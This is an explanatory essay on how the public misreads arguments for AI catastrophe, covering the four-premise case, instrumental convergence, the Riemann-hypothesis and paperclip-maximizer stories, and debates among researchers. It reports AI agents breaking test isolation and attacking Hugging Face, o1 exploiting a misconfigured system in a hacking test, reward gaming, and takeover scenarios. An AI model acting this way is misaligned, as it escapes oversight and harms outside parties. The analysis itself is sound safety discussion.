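# Public misunderstanding of AI catastrophe, and why its strangest scenarios are ridiculed

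## What the argument for AI catastrophe says, and how to tell misunderstanding from disagreement

Some researchers believe that artificial intelligence (AI) could drive humanity extinct, or could leave people alive but with no way to regain control over their future. Either outcome would be an AI catastrophe. The idea is older than the technology, and in 1951 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, wrote that we should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage (reprinted in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025). In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that the first "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention humans would need to make. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies building the most capable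 systems, also signed.

Most people meet this warning as a story. In one, an AI takes over the Earth to get more computers; in another, it turns everything within reach into paperclips. Such stories are easy to remember and easy to laugh at, and they leave out most of the reasoning. The reasoning has four premises:

1. People can build AI that is much more capable than humans.
2. The goals of such an AI may not match ours.
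3. More resources help with almost any goal, and so does staying switched on.
4. An AI of this kind could overpower human resistance.

According to the catastrophe argument, if an AI's goals turned out to be unlike ours, it would probably cause a catastrophe without hating anyone, because people would be in its way or would own something it could use. Sienicki and Sienicki's central thesis in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is that catastrophe doesn't require a hostile machine, and they argue that it doesn't require a conscious one either.

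The conclusion requires all four premises, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together about 41 per cent. At 50 per cent each, the result is about 6 per cent. A person can therefore find every step plausible and still think the conclusion unlikely. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) applies this calculation to a six-step version of the argument, which adds that people will have strong incentives to build such systems and that losing power to them would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith estimated the probability at roughly 5 per cent by 2070, called the figure highly unstable, and a year later raised it to more than 10 per cent.

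### The case for and against each premise

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that would be much more capable than humans at nearly every mental task, from chemistry to negotiation. A pocket calculator doesn't qualify, because it beats everyone at long division but can do little else. Carlsmith thinks a superintelligence is possible partly because a brain has to fit inside a skull and runs on about 20 watts, while a computer can fill a warehouse.

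Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, rejects this first premise. A mathematician, he grants that AI has produced striking results in his field and will increasingly beat people at the tasks we use to measure intelligence. But he sees no sign of a system that keeps improving itself without human help. Existing programs improve parts of their own machinery under human direction. He compares the gap between these programs and a self-improving system to one in biology, where chemists can make many components of a living cell but cannot make a cell. He also asks what numerical target could have led a machine to invent calculus.

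The cell comparison only slightly weakens Carlsmith's version of the argument, which puts little weight on runaway self-improvement because ordinary research might reach superintelligence more slowly. The question about calculus is a broader objection because it challenges the premise itself.

Misalignment, the subject of premise 2, is a mismatch between what an AI pursues and what its makers or users want. In Carlsmith's comparison, an employee who steals from the company is misaligned, while one who gives a bad presentation is incompetent. A more capable thief can do more harm, which is why *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) traces the risk to extraordinary competence, not malfunction.

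This fault has already appeared in harmless cases. One experimental agent was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head so that it saw none. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined the same fault in a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible. It gives tumours to every living person, because that is the quickest way to test drugs.

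Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, repeats both examples to question the step from one to the other. He put Russell's scenario to GPT-4o, by then far from the best model available, and it refused the plan and gave moral reasons. He argues that systems that learn from nearly everything people have written understand that nobody wants a cure obtained that way. This is a fair objection to the idea of a machine that takes its instructions too literally. It is weaker against a machine that understands what we want but pursues something else, as a con man does. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is also weak evidence of what it would do with real power.

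Premise 3 needs two more terms. An instrumental goal is something we pursue because it helps us reach another goal. Money is one for most of us, because we want it for what it buys. A baker and a round-the-world sailor want different things from life, yet both save money and look before crossing the road. Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents in general, even those with very different final goals, would seek many of the same instrumental goals, such as resources and survival.

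Thorstad's main objection is that this hypothesis conflates three claims of very different strength: that power would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will do so however much this harms everyone else. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he likes being paid. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he were sure of getting away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The catastrophe argument needs the strongest claim, but its defenders often give evidence only for the weakest.

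Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to give premise 3 a mathematical basis. Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room with two other states in which it could stay. It values one of the three states most, but we have no idea which. In two cases out of three, its favourite is in the room, so it avoids shutdown. Turner and colleagues proved a general form of this result. Whatever rewards one starts with, at least as many ways of reshuffling them among the states favour the choice that keeps more options open as favour the alternative.

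Thorstad replies that if we replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep, the same arithmetic implies that most agents will end up counting sheep for ever. Either engineers could make AI safe that way, or we can learn little from counting states about how a real agent would behave. He is right, at least, that a count of possible goals does not predict which goals developers will instil.

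Some evidence from real systems has appeared since he wrote. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents, supposedly isolated from one another during a test of their hacking skills, communicated through an unauthorised message board, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote an investigation of the incident by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, said in September that the agents had worked hard to get better internet infrastructure because it might be useful later. This is a real case of AI systems pursuing instrumental goals, though it is far less extreme than sacrificing humanity to gain power.

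Defenders of premise 4 often start with the example of chimpanzees, whose fate depends on humans because we are smarter, not because we are stronger. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but imperfect. Chimpanzees are much smarter than mice but never gained control over them. Chimpanzees also had no influence over how humans evolved, whereas we shape the AI we build.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI will probably become more capable but deny that capability turns into power by itself. They argue that organisations hand over power in stages, after a system has proved itself on smaller jobs, and can keep audits, access limits and automatic cut-offs in place. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their theses,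 including the claim that such controls are enough without alignment (getting the AI's goals right). The attack on Hugging Face is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument because it began inside a test, though it was far from catastrophic.

Premise 4 must also be stronger if the predicted outcome is literal extinction rather than loss of control. People live scattered across the planet in very different conditions, and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that anyone who predicts extinction must explain why all of them would fail to survive or adapt.

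### Who believes what

New Humanist, a British magazine, has collected some of the best-known estimates of the danger from AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, puts the risk that AI wipes out humanity within 30 years at 10 per cent if governments do not regulate it strongly. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, puts the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence. Yann LeCun, as distinguished a pioneer as Hinton, rates the danger below that of an asteroid strike. These estimates cover different events and periods, so they are not directly comparable, but these people do disagree widely about the danger.

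*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. The gap suggests that a minority gave very high estimates while most gave low ones.

Academic writers who have studied the argument closely often neither fully accept nor dismiss it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that the step from misalignment to takeover is credible but not established. In a 2023 review quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rose Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that it is zero.

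Many serious people worry more about other risks from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, by which they mean that we do not know whether the true risk is zero, and that further research could tell us. They care more about entrenched discrimination, mass surveillance, job losses and concentrated power, all of which come from people using AI to advance their own interests.

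Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts in several rounds, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. Power centralisation, false information, and weapons and cyberattacks were among the five risks the experts judged gravest for the next five years. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a "catastrophic" outcome, but the threshold for "catastrophic" was a million deaths or a loss of 100 billion dollars, so those figures are not odds of extinction.

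Misuse and slow damage can also lead to the same end. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could cause the deaths of nearly everyone into five groups. In four of them, somebody intends to kill, which may be a state, an institution, an individual or an AI. The fifth covers deaths that nobody intends, such as in a world where machines gradually take over work and then politics, until solar panels are more profitable than crops and humans, by then a poor minority, starve. A reader can reject premise 3 and still find that scenario worrying.

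### Misunderstanding, disagreement and ridicule

Take Russell's cancer machine again, and three things a person might say about it.

Someone who says "Computers have no feelings, so one could never hate us enough to do that" has misunderstood the argument, because none of its four premises mentions hatred or feelings. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* calls it a common misconception that a misaligned AI must be conscious to pose a threat.

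"A machine able to run those trials would know that nobody wants a cure on such terms, and its makers would have caught a cruder version while it was still sorting lab samples." This is disagreement, because it gives a reason for rejecting premise 2. Whether the reason is good or bad, a defender of the argument should answer it.

The remark "Can't wait for my free tumour from Doctor Robot" is ridicule that doesn't address the argument, so it doesn't show whether the speaker has understood it.

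A quick way to sort such remarks is to ask which premise each would undermine if it were true. The remark that machines lack feelings undermines none of the four, so on its own it is a misunderstanding. It becomes a disagreement if the speaker adds that only a conscious being can have goals, because that is a reason against premise 2. Believers can misunderstand the argument too, for example by fearing the cancer machine as a prediction when it is meant as an illustration.

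The same person often ridicules the argument and gives reasons for disagreeing with it. LeCun has called the whole debate "BS", according to New Humanist, but he has also explained his reasons at length. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) compares them with those of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. LeCun expects AI to become more capable gradually and defences to keep pace, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that extinction allows no second attempt. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable, and they largely agree about what AI can do now.

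The same pattern appeared in the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed. Where optimists and pessimists about existential risk contradicted each other, about two-thirds of the underlying disagreements were about causes or forecasts, 19 per cent were about present facts and 11 per cent were about values. These percentages are rough, because language models classified the disagreements and all the interviews came from one show, but they are still evidence against the idea that one side simply hasn't heard the facts.

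The answers to four questions show what happened when the public laughed at a warning. What did the speaker claim, and was it a forecast or an illustration? What did the audience hear? Did people ridicule one of the premises, a distorted version of them, or only the speaker? And what did correction achieve? Correction can change someone's mind about what the argument says without changing their mind about whether it is true. A listener who drops the objection about hatred may go on to reject premise 4, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. The explanation has still worked, even if the listener's estimate of the danger hasn't changed.

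## The AI that takes over the Earth to get more computers

In one of the two best-known stories about AI catastrophe, somebody asks a superintelligence to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how closely the count of prime numbers follows a simple formula. The AI works out that more computers would improve its chances, so it turns the Earth into computers, killing everyone. Nobody has proved the hypothesis, despite a million-dollar prize (Scientific American, *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*).

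Many versions add that the AI turns everything into computronium. Norman Margolus and Tommaso Toffoli of MIT imagined a material of this kind in 1991, and the word now usually means matter rearranged to compute as efficiently as possible. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a guide to building AI that helps people, defines it strictly. A computer with moving parts made of a few thousand atoms each would probably be too crude to qualify. A better candidate would be a block in which every atom does some of the computing, which nobody knows how to make.

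### Where the story comes from

People usually credit the story to Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, but the evidence for this is mostly people's memories. Yudkowsky recorded it in section 5.2.6 of his guide as the "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe". In his version, the AI converts the whole solar system into computers. In his glossary, he recalls first hearing the story from Minsky in slightly different words, but he gives no date or occasion.

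Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his books on nanotechnology, recalled a conversation with Minsky around 1990. That would make the idea at least a decade older than Yudkowsky's text. Drexler also wrote an endorsement for Yudkowsky's guide, so the two recollections may not be fully independent.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig introduced students to the story in the 2003 edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook. In their one-sentence version, the AI takes over all the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. They write that Minsky "once suggested" it, which gives a reader little to check.

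Online reference entries repeat the attribution to Minsky without adding evidence for it. LessWrong is a forum where many people who fear AI catastrophe write. The editor who created its entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* noted that he was adding it so that a new edition of Yudkowsky's guide could link to it. In the more cautiously worded Alignment Forum entry, the idea only "possibly originates" with Minsky.

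Minsky did write about the general problem. Muehlhauser (2012), in a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, lists a 1984 text by Minsky among works on machines that follow their rules and produce results nobody wanted. The main example among these works is a 1947 story by Jack Williamson, in which machines ordered to guard people from harm interfere in every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists. We can be fairly confident that Minsky told some version of the mathematical story, but less confident about when he told it or what he said.

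In 2001 Yudkowsky hardly worried that an AI would take over the Earth to get more computers, though he later became pessimistic about AI. He saw two ways it could happen. In one, an AI solving a problem as a favour to somebody fails to notice that destroying the solar system would upset them. He thought this very unlikely, because an AI clever enough to rebuild the solar system would be clever enough to notice. He thought even a crude check on how many grams of matter a plan affects would make it think harder. He also expected such mistakes to appear first in the laboratory, in harmless forms.

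In the other, the programmers make the proof the AI's only final goal. Yudkowsky called this "sheer gibbering stupidity". We want a proof for further reasons, such as telling other mathematicians about it, and we don't want it badly enough to kill six billion people (the world's population at the time). An AI told only to find a proof would have none of that context. But he thought milder forms of the mistake were common, especially among people who hoped to control an AI by giving it fixed orders.

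He also complained that people brought up stories of wishes granted too literally "far too often" for how likely and serious the problem was. Sceptics were already using the Riemann story to argue against short definitions of good behaviour for AI. People who laugh and say that nobody would build anything so stupid are making an objection that Yudkowsky published in 2001.

### Why a finished proof might not be enough

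An AI that already had its proof would have no obvious reason to want more computers. In his guide, Yudkowsky points out that an AI whose only goal is a one-off task has no use even for its own survival once the task is done. The story therefore makes sense only if some doubt remains about whether the proof is correct. *Notes on a Path to AI Assistance in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) describes a hypothetical AI that produces a million lines of dense, incomprehensible proof. Its makers, and perhaps the AI itself, might then wonder whether there was a mistake on line 640,000.

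Suppose that the AI scores 1 if its proof is correct and 0 if it isn't, and that it is 99 per cent sure the proof is correct. Its expected score is 0.99. If each doubling of its computers allows enough checking to halve the remaining doubt, the first doubling raises the expected score by 0.005, the second by 0.0025, and so on. The gains shrink but never reach zero. An AI that picks the plan with the highest expected score will therefore always choose another doubling, as long as getting the computers doesn't otherwise lower that score.

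Now subtract 0.001 from the score for each doubling.

| Doublings | Remaining doubt | Gain from the latest doubling | Gain after the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | – | – |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.005 | +0.004 |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.0025 | +0.0015 |
| 3 | 0.125% | 0.00125 | +0.00025 |
| 4 | 0.0625% | 0.000625 | −0.000375 |

The fourth doubling would make the AI worse off, so it stops after three. If it starts with one tonne of hardware, it ends with eight. Without the penalty, it would need about 72 doublings to use up the mass of the Earth, and the last would improve its score by about two parts in a trillion trillion. A penalty of one millionth per doubling would stop it after 13, when it would have slightly more metal than the Eiffel Tower.

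The AI could also weigh each doubling against delay or damage to other people instead of money. If each doubling takes a month, and the AI values a proof 0.1 per cent less for each month of delay, it also stops after three doublings.

The story therefore depends on the AI having a goal for which no result is good enough, and giving no weight to anything it destroys. It also assumes that more hardware always reduces doubt, which is questionable. If every step of a proof is spelled out, an ordinary computer can check it, and a second computer can check the first. Other doubts, such as whether the basic axioms of mathematics contradict one another, might remain however much hardware the AI has. If the doubt stops shrinking, the AI has no reason to acquire more computers, even if they are free.

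The sceptic's case is easy to make when the goal is a proof, because the score can never exceed 1. If the goal is to make as many of something as possible, as in the paperclip story, more resources can keep bringing large gains, and a small drawback to acquiring them may not stop the AI.

In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Alexander Turner considers the objection that designers would never give an AI a goal as narrow as settling one conjecture. He answers that the story would go much the same way for the vast majority of possible formal goals. This answer faces the same objection as his theorem about keeping options open, which is that developers don't pick goals at random.

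The forum post *Prediction* presents the story as a forecast. It claims that any AI that is beyond human control and has a goal with no time limit, whatever the goal, would turn the Earth into a giant computer. According to the post, the AI would first make itself more intelligent so that it could find better plans and beat possible rivals. It might put off its actual goal for millions of years.

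Commenters found several weak points in the post. A solid ball is the worst shape for getting rid of heat, so an AI might do better to put its computers in orbit around the Sun. Extra intelligence may stop being useful, since even the most intelligent player can't win a chess game from a bad enough starting position. And an AI that cared more about the near future wouldn't wait so long. The writer replied that only the Earth's surface would need to become a computer, which would be just as bad for us, and that a large enough gain could justify a long delay even for an impatient AI. That may be true of some goals, but the post claims it of any goal without a time limit.

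### Are real systems like that?

Nobody is known to have built an AI with one endless goal and no costs. Companies set budgets for their AI agents and pay for the computing the agents use. Klainerman mentions a recent feat in mathematics that reportedly took as many as 10,000 agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing. This suggests that a great deal of computing can help with hard mathematics, which is one part of the story.

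But the AI in the table stops because the cost is part of its own score. If an AI doesn't care about the bill, a company's budget restrains the AI only as long as people can enforce it.

In 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published an essay by Yudkowsky, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, which argues that companies will tend to build AI that tries hard to reach its goals. One of his examples is o1, an OpenAI model that took a hacking test that year. It had to break into a program and read a hidden text, but the program had failed to start. The model searched the network and found a badly configured control system, which it used to start a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the text.

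Yudkowsky argues that training an AI to solve hard problems also trains it to notice failure and try another way. He doubts any company would settle for an AI that did less. He says that if OpenAI built a superintelligence that went off into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another.

He is probably right about the commercial pressure, but a system can be persistent without having an unlimited goal. He also gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program that contests every pawn. It has never tried to get a second computer, because its calculations cover only the chessboard. The o1 model did go beyond the obvious route, but only to get a single piece of text.

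The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is stronger evidence. A test had accidentally given OpenAI's agents tasks that they couldn't complete honestly. An impossible task can have the same effect as doubt that never quite disappears, because the agent always has a reason to try again. The harm to an outside company didn't stop the agents, though their aims were still far smaller than taking over the Earth.

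Designers could try to limit the AI's goals so that it wouldn't keep seeking more computers. Yudkowsky gives two reasons this might fail. An AI content with a good-enough result might still build a helper that never stops working, if that were the easiest way to get the result. Training might also leave an AI with a hundred goals, and limits on ninety-nine wouldn't help much if a little more energy always served the last one. Nobody can yet test either argument on a superintelligence. They are reasons to doubt that a limit would hold, but they don't show that an AI would start without one.

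### Would it leave us a little sunlight?

Even an AI that wanted ever more resources might have no reason to kill us, because the Earth is a small part of what it could use. The Earth is about 6,400 kilometres in radius and 150 million kilometres from the Sun, so it catches only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement called a Dyson sphere, could leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth and still collect almost all of the Sun's light.

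The gap would have to follow the Earth around its orbit. A permanent gap along the whole orbit would let through about four parts in 100,000 of the Sun's light, which is roughly 100,000 times as much as the moving gap but still very little.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of MIRI explains why an AI that was completely indifferent to us would kill us anyway. It could take both the Sun's energy and the energy stored in living things, as long as the living things yielded more energy than it used to collect them. It might also kill us without ever touching us, because everything on Earth would freeze if it blocked the sunlight. And people who had built one superintelligence could build another, so killing them might be easier than guarding against a rival.

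Soares answers the objection that we haven't killed all the cows by saying that cows are still useful to us. The number of horses fell sharply after the car arrived, and he thinks the remaining ones survive because some people like them.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training chatbots on human feedback, replied in the comments that Soares should use numbers. He guessed that killing us would give an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Keeping the Earth habitable might slow its expansion by about a month, which would also lose it very little in the long run.

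Christiano argued that so little is at stake that even a faint preference for or against our survival would matter more to an AI than the resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about 100 dollars a year. People willingly spend more than that to protect the environment and to honour gods they don't believe in. AI systems will probably have messy preferences too, and he thought these could easily include slight regard for the civilisation that made them.

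Christiano wasn't telling people to relax. He thought an AI takeover reasonably likely to cause billions of deaths, with a probability nearer 50 per cent than 99. But he thought that deaths from pure indifference were less likely than deaths from three other causes:

- Several AIs might fight one another, and the one that expanded a few days faster might win.
- A fairly weak AI might kill people in order to take power, for example by carrying out a threat.
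- An AI might have some particular wish that is bad for us, such as turning the Earth, of all places, into a giant data centre.

The last of these would lead to the same outcome as Minsky's story, but for a different reason. The AI would turn the Earth into computers because it preferred to, even though it could easily do without the planet.

Soares answered that he hadn't thought much about these possibilities, because his post was only about complete indifference. He doubted that AIs would fight long wars with each other, since he expected one to get decisively ahead. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans. But it might then replace us with an improved copy that suited its own tastes, which he would count as killing us.

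Yudkowsky's 2024 essay answers a cruder argument, popular among people who want AI development to go faster, that we are safe because the solar system is large. He compares the Earth's share of the Sun's light to the same share of the 170 billion dollars owned by Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods billionaire. That share is 77.18 dollars, and Arnault won't send you 77 dollars just because he has plenty left. On the same scale, leaving a permanent gap for sunlight along the Earth's orbit would be a gift of nearly seven million dollars.

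The gains from trade don't guarantee that an AI would let us buy sunlight. David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, trade in hot dogs and buns reduces the more productive country's work from 26 hours to 25 and the other's from 50 to 45. But the calculation assumes that both countries go on existing. It doesn't show that the more productive country gains more from trading than from taking the other's land. Yudkowsky says that, for the same reason, it doesn't keep unwanted horses from being sent to the glue factory.

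Taking resources can also use up a lot of them. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) models an AI that uses resources to gain power and can then seize whatever belongs to weaker agents. If every small increase in power brings in more resources than it uses, the AI continues until it has everything. If at some point an increase would use more than it brings in, the AI may stop earlier, as the one in the table does. Human resistance could increase the resources the AI needs, but only if it was strong enough to matter to a superintelligence.

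Yudkowsky is right that the size of the solar system doesn't protect us by itself. The billionaire Bernard Arnault can easily afford a 77-dollar biscuit, but he would buy it only if he wanted it. Keeping eight billion human bodies running takes about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An AI that cared about us could spare that much even if the solar system were small.

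This doesn't answer Christiano, who argues that something in a powerful AI's preferences might easily favour us, and that very little would be enough. He never claimed that plentiful sunlight alone would keep us safe. Yudkowsky does say that Arnault could fund fewer than three billion causes at 77 dollars each, so a random choice would probably miss any particular one. But an AI that people built and trained on human writing is more likely to have some regard for us than for a random cause, though the same origins could also make it hostile or make it want to change us. Soares thinks that giving an AI even slight care of the right kind is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem, and this is where he and Christiano really disagree.

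Other people in the discussion were just as divided. One commenter at first gave a 50 per cent chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99 per cent of people after taking over, and later lowered this to about 20 per cent. Another, a regular reader of the forum, was surprised to learn that most people there didn't put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent, so it isn't strange that outsiders get this wrong too.

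### What gets lost when people retell it

In short retellings, which leave out all the conditions, the AI kills us because "it needs our resources", and many listeners imagine that it is hungry. People who discuss these scenarios encourage this with the words they choose. The forum post *On Eating the Sun* calls the Sun "nutritious", meaning that it has a lot of the mass and energy needed for making computers, and Yudkowsky writes about superintelligences that eat all the sunlight. The comparison is misleading because hunger goes away after a meal, whereas the AI in the table has no appetite and stops only when another doubling is no longer worth it.

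Other people think the scenario is about greed, and answer that a computer can't be greedy. Like the objection that machines can't hate us, this misses the argument, because an AI that picks the highest-scoring plan doesn't have to enjoy owning anything. "Why would it need the Earth when it has the Sun?" is a much better question, even when asked as a joke, because Christiano's objection also starts from the resources available beyond the Earth.

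The most literal misreading is that the AI wants human bodies or brains as computer parts. Films have encouraged this misreading, especially *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in pods and draw energy from their bodies. Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that he liked the film but said it was all wrong about AI. His own best-known line on the subject, which Soares quotes, has probably added to the confusion: "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else."

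The line is about raw material. A brain would be a poor component for such a machine. Yudkowsky's guide cites a design on paper for a one-kilogram computer with about 10,000 times the highest estimate of a brain's capacity. Our atoms would add little either, since all human bodies together make up less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass. In most versions of the argument, we die because the AI changes the conditions we depend on or because we might interfere with it, rather than because of what our bodies are made of.

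Retelling the prediction can also make it sound more certain than it is. One commenter on Soares's post objected that if death isn't nearly certain after an AI takeover, people who say it is are misleading the public. He compared them to climate activists who claim that missing the next emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares rejected the charge, saying that his post had never tried to show that an AI would be indifferent and that he had said so more than once. The prediction depends on that indifference, but the condition is easy to drop, and someone who hears only "AI will kill us for our atoms" won't know about it.

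Explaining all this would remove some of the ridicule, but the scenario would still be strange. A commenter on *On Eating the Sun*, who clearly understood the idea, was baffled by how casually people on the forum talked about dismantling the Sun. He thought that most people would want to go on living on the Earth in their own bodies, and that if humanity did take the Sun apart, it would probably be because of something very bad, such as a fanatical dictatorship.

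## The paperclip maximizer and how it came to be misread

The paperclip maximizer, the other famous story about AI catastrophe, has much the same plot as Minsky's story about the Riemann hypothesis, but a sillier goal. A superintelligence is trying to make as many paperclips as possible, so it turns the Earth into paperclip factories and everyone dies. The story uses paperclips because nobody wants that many of them, whereas a mathematician might badly want the Riemann hypothesis settled.

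The earliest known full telling is in a short conference paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), where it takes up about three sentences. Bostrom lists ways a superintelligence would differ from other technologies, one of which is that its motives need not resemble ours. It might have a "completely arbitrary" goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist any attempt to change it. A few pages later he explains that this could happen if well-meaning programmers made a big mistake in designing the AI's goals, and that the AI would then start turning first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

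The paper has no factory owner, and nobody in it asks for paperclips. Bostrom concluded that the safest course was to build superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, rather than to stop building AI. He thought superintelligence would probably arrive sooner or later and could protect us from other dangers, such as nanotechnology weapons.

### A clever mind with a trivial goal

The story illustrates what Bostrom later called the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines this as the claim that, in principle, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal can be. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is final goals, nearly every point on the graph is a possible AI. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end,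 not wisdom or kindness. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may not have room for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not remain intelligent for long.

In the podcast transcript *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (MIRI, 2018), Yudkowsky explains the orthogonality thesis by imagining a visitor from another dimension who offers humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip we make. We would become very good at making paperclips, and we would keep growing food and doing research, because starving or ignorant people make fewer of them. Yudkowsky claims that a machine could do all this just as well if it wanted the paperclips for their own sake. It would only have to keep working out which plan leads to the most paperclips, which is a question of fact, and then carry out that plan.

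Many people feel that anything so clever would notice that paperclips are pointless. Bostrom answers with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of an imaginary man who cares about pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Perhaps he is irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. Similarly, even if there are moral truths that every fully rational being would act on, a machine might plan brilliantly without being able to grasp them.

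The thesis is only a claim about what is possible. To argue that the danger is likely, Bostrom also needs to claim that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. That claim looked more plausible in 2012 than it does now, because developers have since built systems that talk as if they had human values, and it isn't obvious how anyone would build an equally capable one whose only goal was to make paperclips.

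The physicist David Deutsch, another of Harris's guests, thinks of future AIs as our descendants, with values that grow out of ours. He could be right even if the orthogonality thesis is true, because his argument is about the minds we are likely to build.

The paperclip's dullness serves two purposes. First, it avoids the feelings that a goal such as curing cancer or winning a war would bring in. Second, it helps answer an argument that Yudkowsky remembers from a mailing list, where somebody asked him what right we have to constrain beings smarter than ourselves, who will surely create something worthwhile even if we can't foresee it. He wanted an example of a future that nobody could defend in this way, however open-minded they were about strange kinds of value. He says that a paperclip still seems pointless however long we stare at it.

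### Who told it first

On 11 March 2003 Yudkowsky mentioned an AI devoted to "manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips" in a message to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology. He didn't explain the example or present it as new. Bostrom gave his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that began on 28 July, and it appeared on his website within days. But he presumably wrote it some months earlier, so these dates don't show who had the idea first.

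The two men knew each other's work. Bostrom cites Yudkowsky twice in the paper on other matters, but credits nobody for the paperclip example. When Harris asked where the story came from, Yudkowsky said, "As far as I know, it's me", then added that it could still be Bostrom. In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find an earlier message he remembered sending. Somebody later had an AI model search the archives of two mailing lists, and it found no such message.

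On this evidence, Yudkowsky made the first known mention of the paperclip maximizer, and Bostrom told the first known story about it. Who came first matters mainly because they meant different things by it.

### Two ways to end up with paperclips

In the version most people know, the owner of a paperclip factory tells an AI to make as many paperclips as it can. The AI obeys and never stops. The lesson is the same as in stories about genies, that we should be careful how we word a wish.

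The details vary between retellings, but in nearly all of them somebody chooses the AI's goal. An early press account, *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014), credits Bostrom alone and describes a machine "programmed" to get paperclips. Its moral is "bad programming, end of the human race". The computer scientist Venkat Arun, in *Let's make paperclips!*, asks us to imagine giving an AI one objective. TDWI's *Paperclips and the End of the World*, an explainer for people who work with data, also begins with an AI "given a single goal".

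In Yudkowsky's version, the developers want something good and never mention paperclips. They train the AI by repeatedly adjusting it so that it scores better. But this selects for behaviour, and an AI could behave well in training for many different reasons. He compares training with evolution, which in effect trained our ancestors only to spread their genes. It produced a species with hundreds of other goals, such as friendship and music, and many of us use contraception.

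Training might likewise leave an AI with a goal that goes along with high scores while the AI is weak but leads to something else once the AI is powerful enough to achieve it fully. "Paperclips" stands for that something else. Yudkowsky imagined tiny molecular shapes that happened to look like paperclips, tiny because, if every one counts equally, the smallest take the fewest resources to make. He has since said that the size doesn't matter and that giant mechanical clocks would illustrate the same point. When asked how often an uncontrolled superintelligence would mainly want tiny shapes, he guessed odds of one to three, and thought he might be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred either way. The shapes are therefore closer to an illustration than to a forecast, though he does forecast that the goal would be worthless to us.

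| | Popular version | Bostrom's paper | Yudkowsky's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the makers want? | Paperclips | Something good | Something good |
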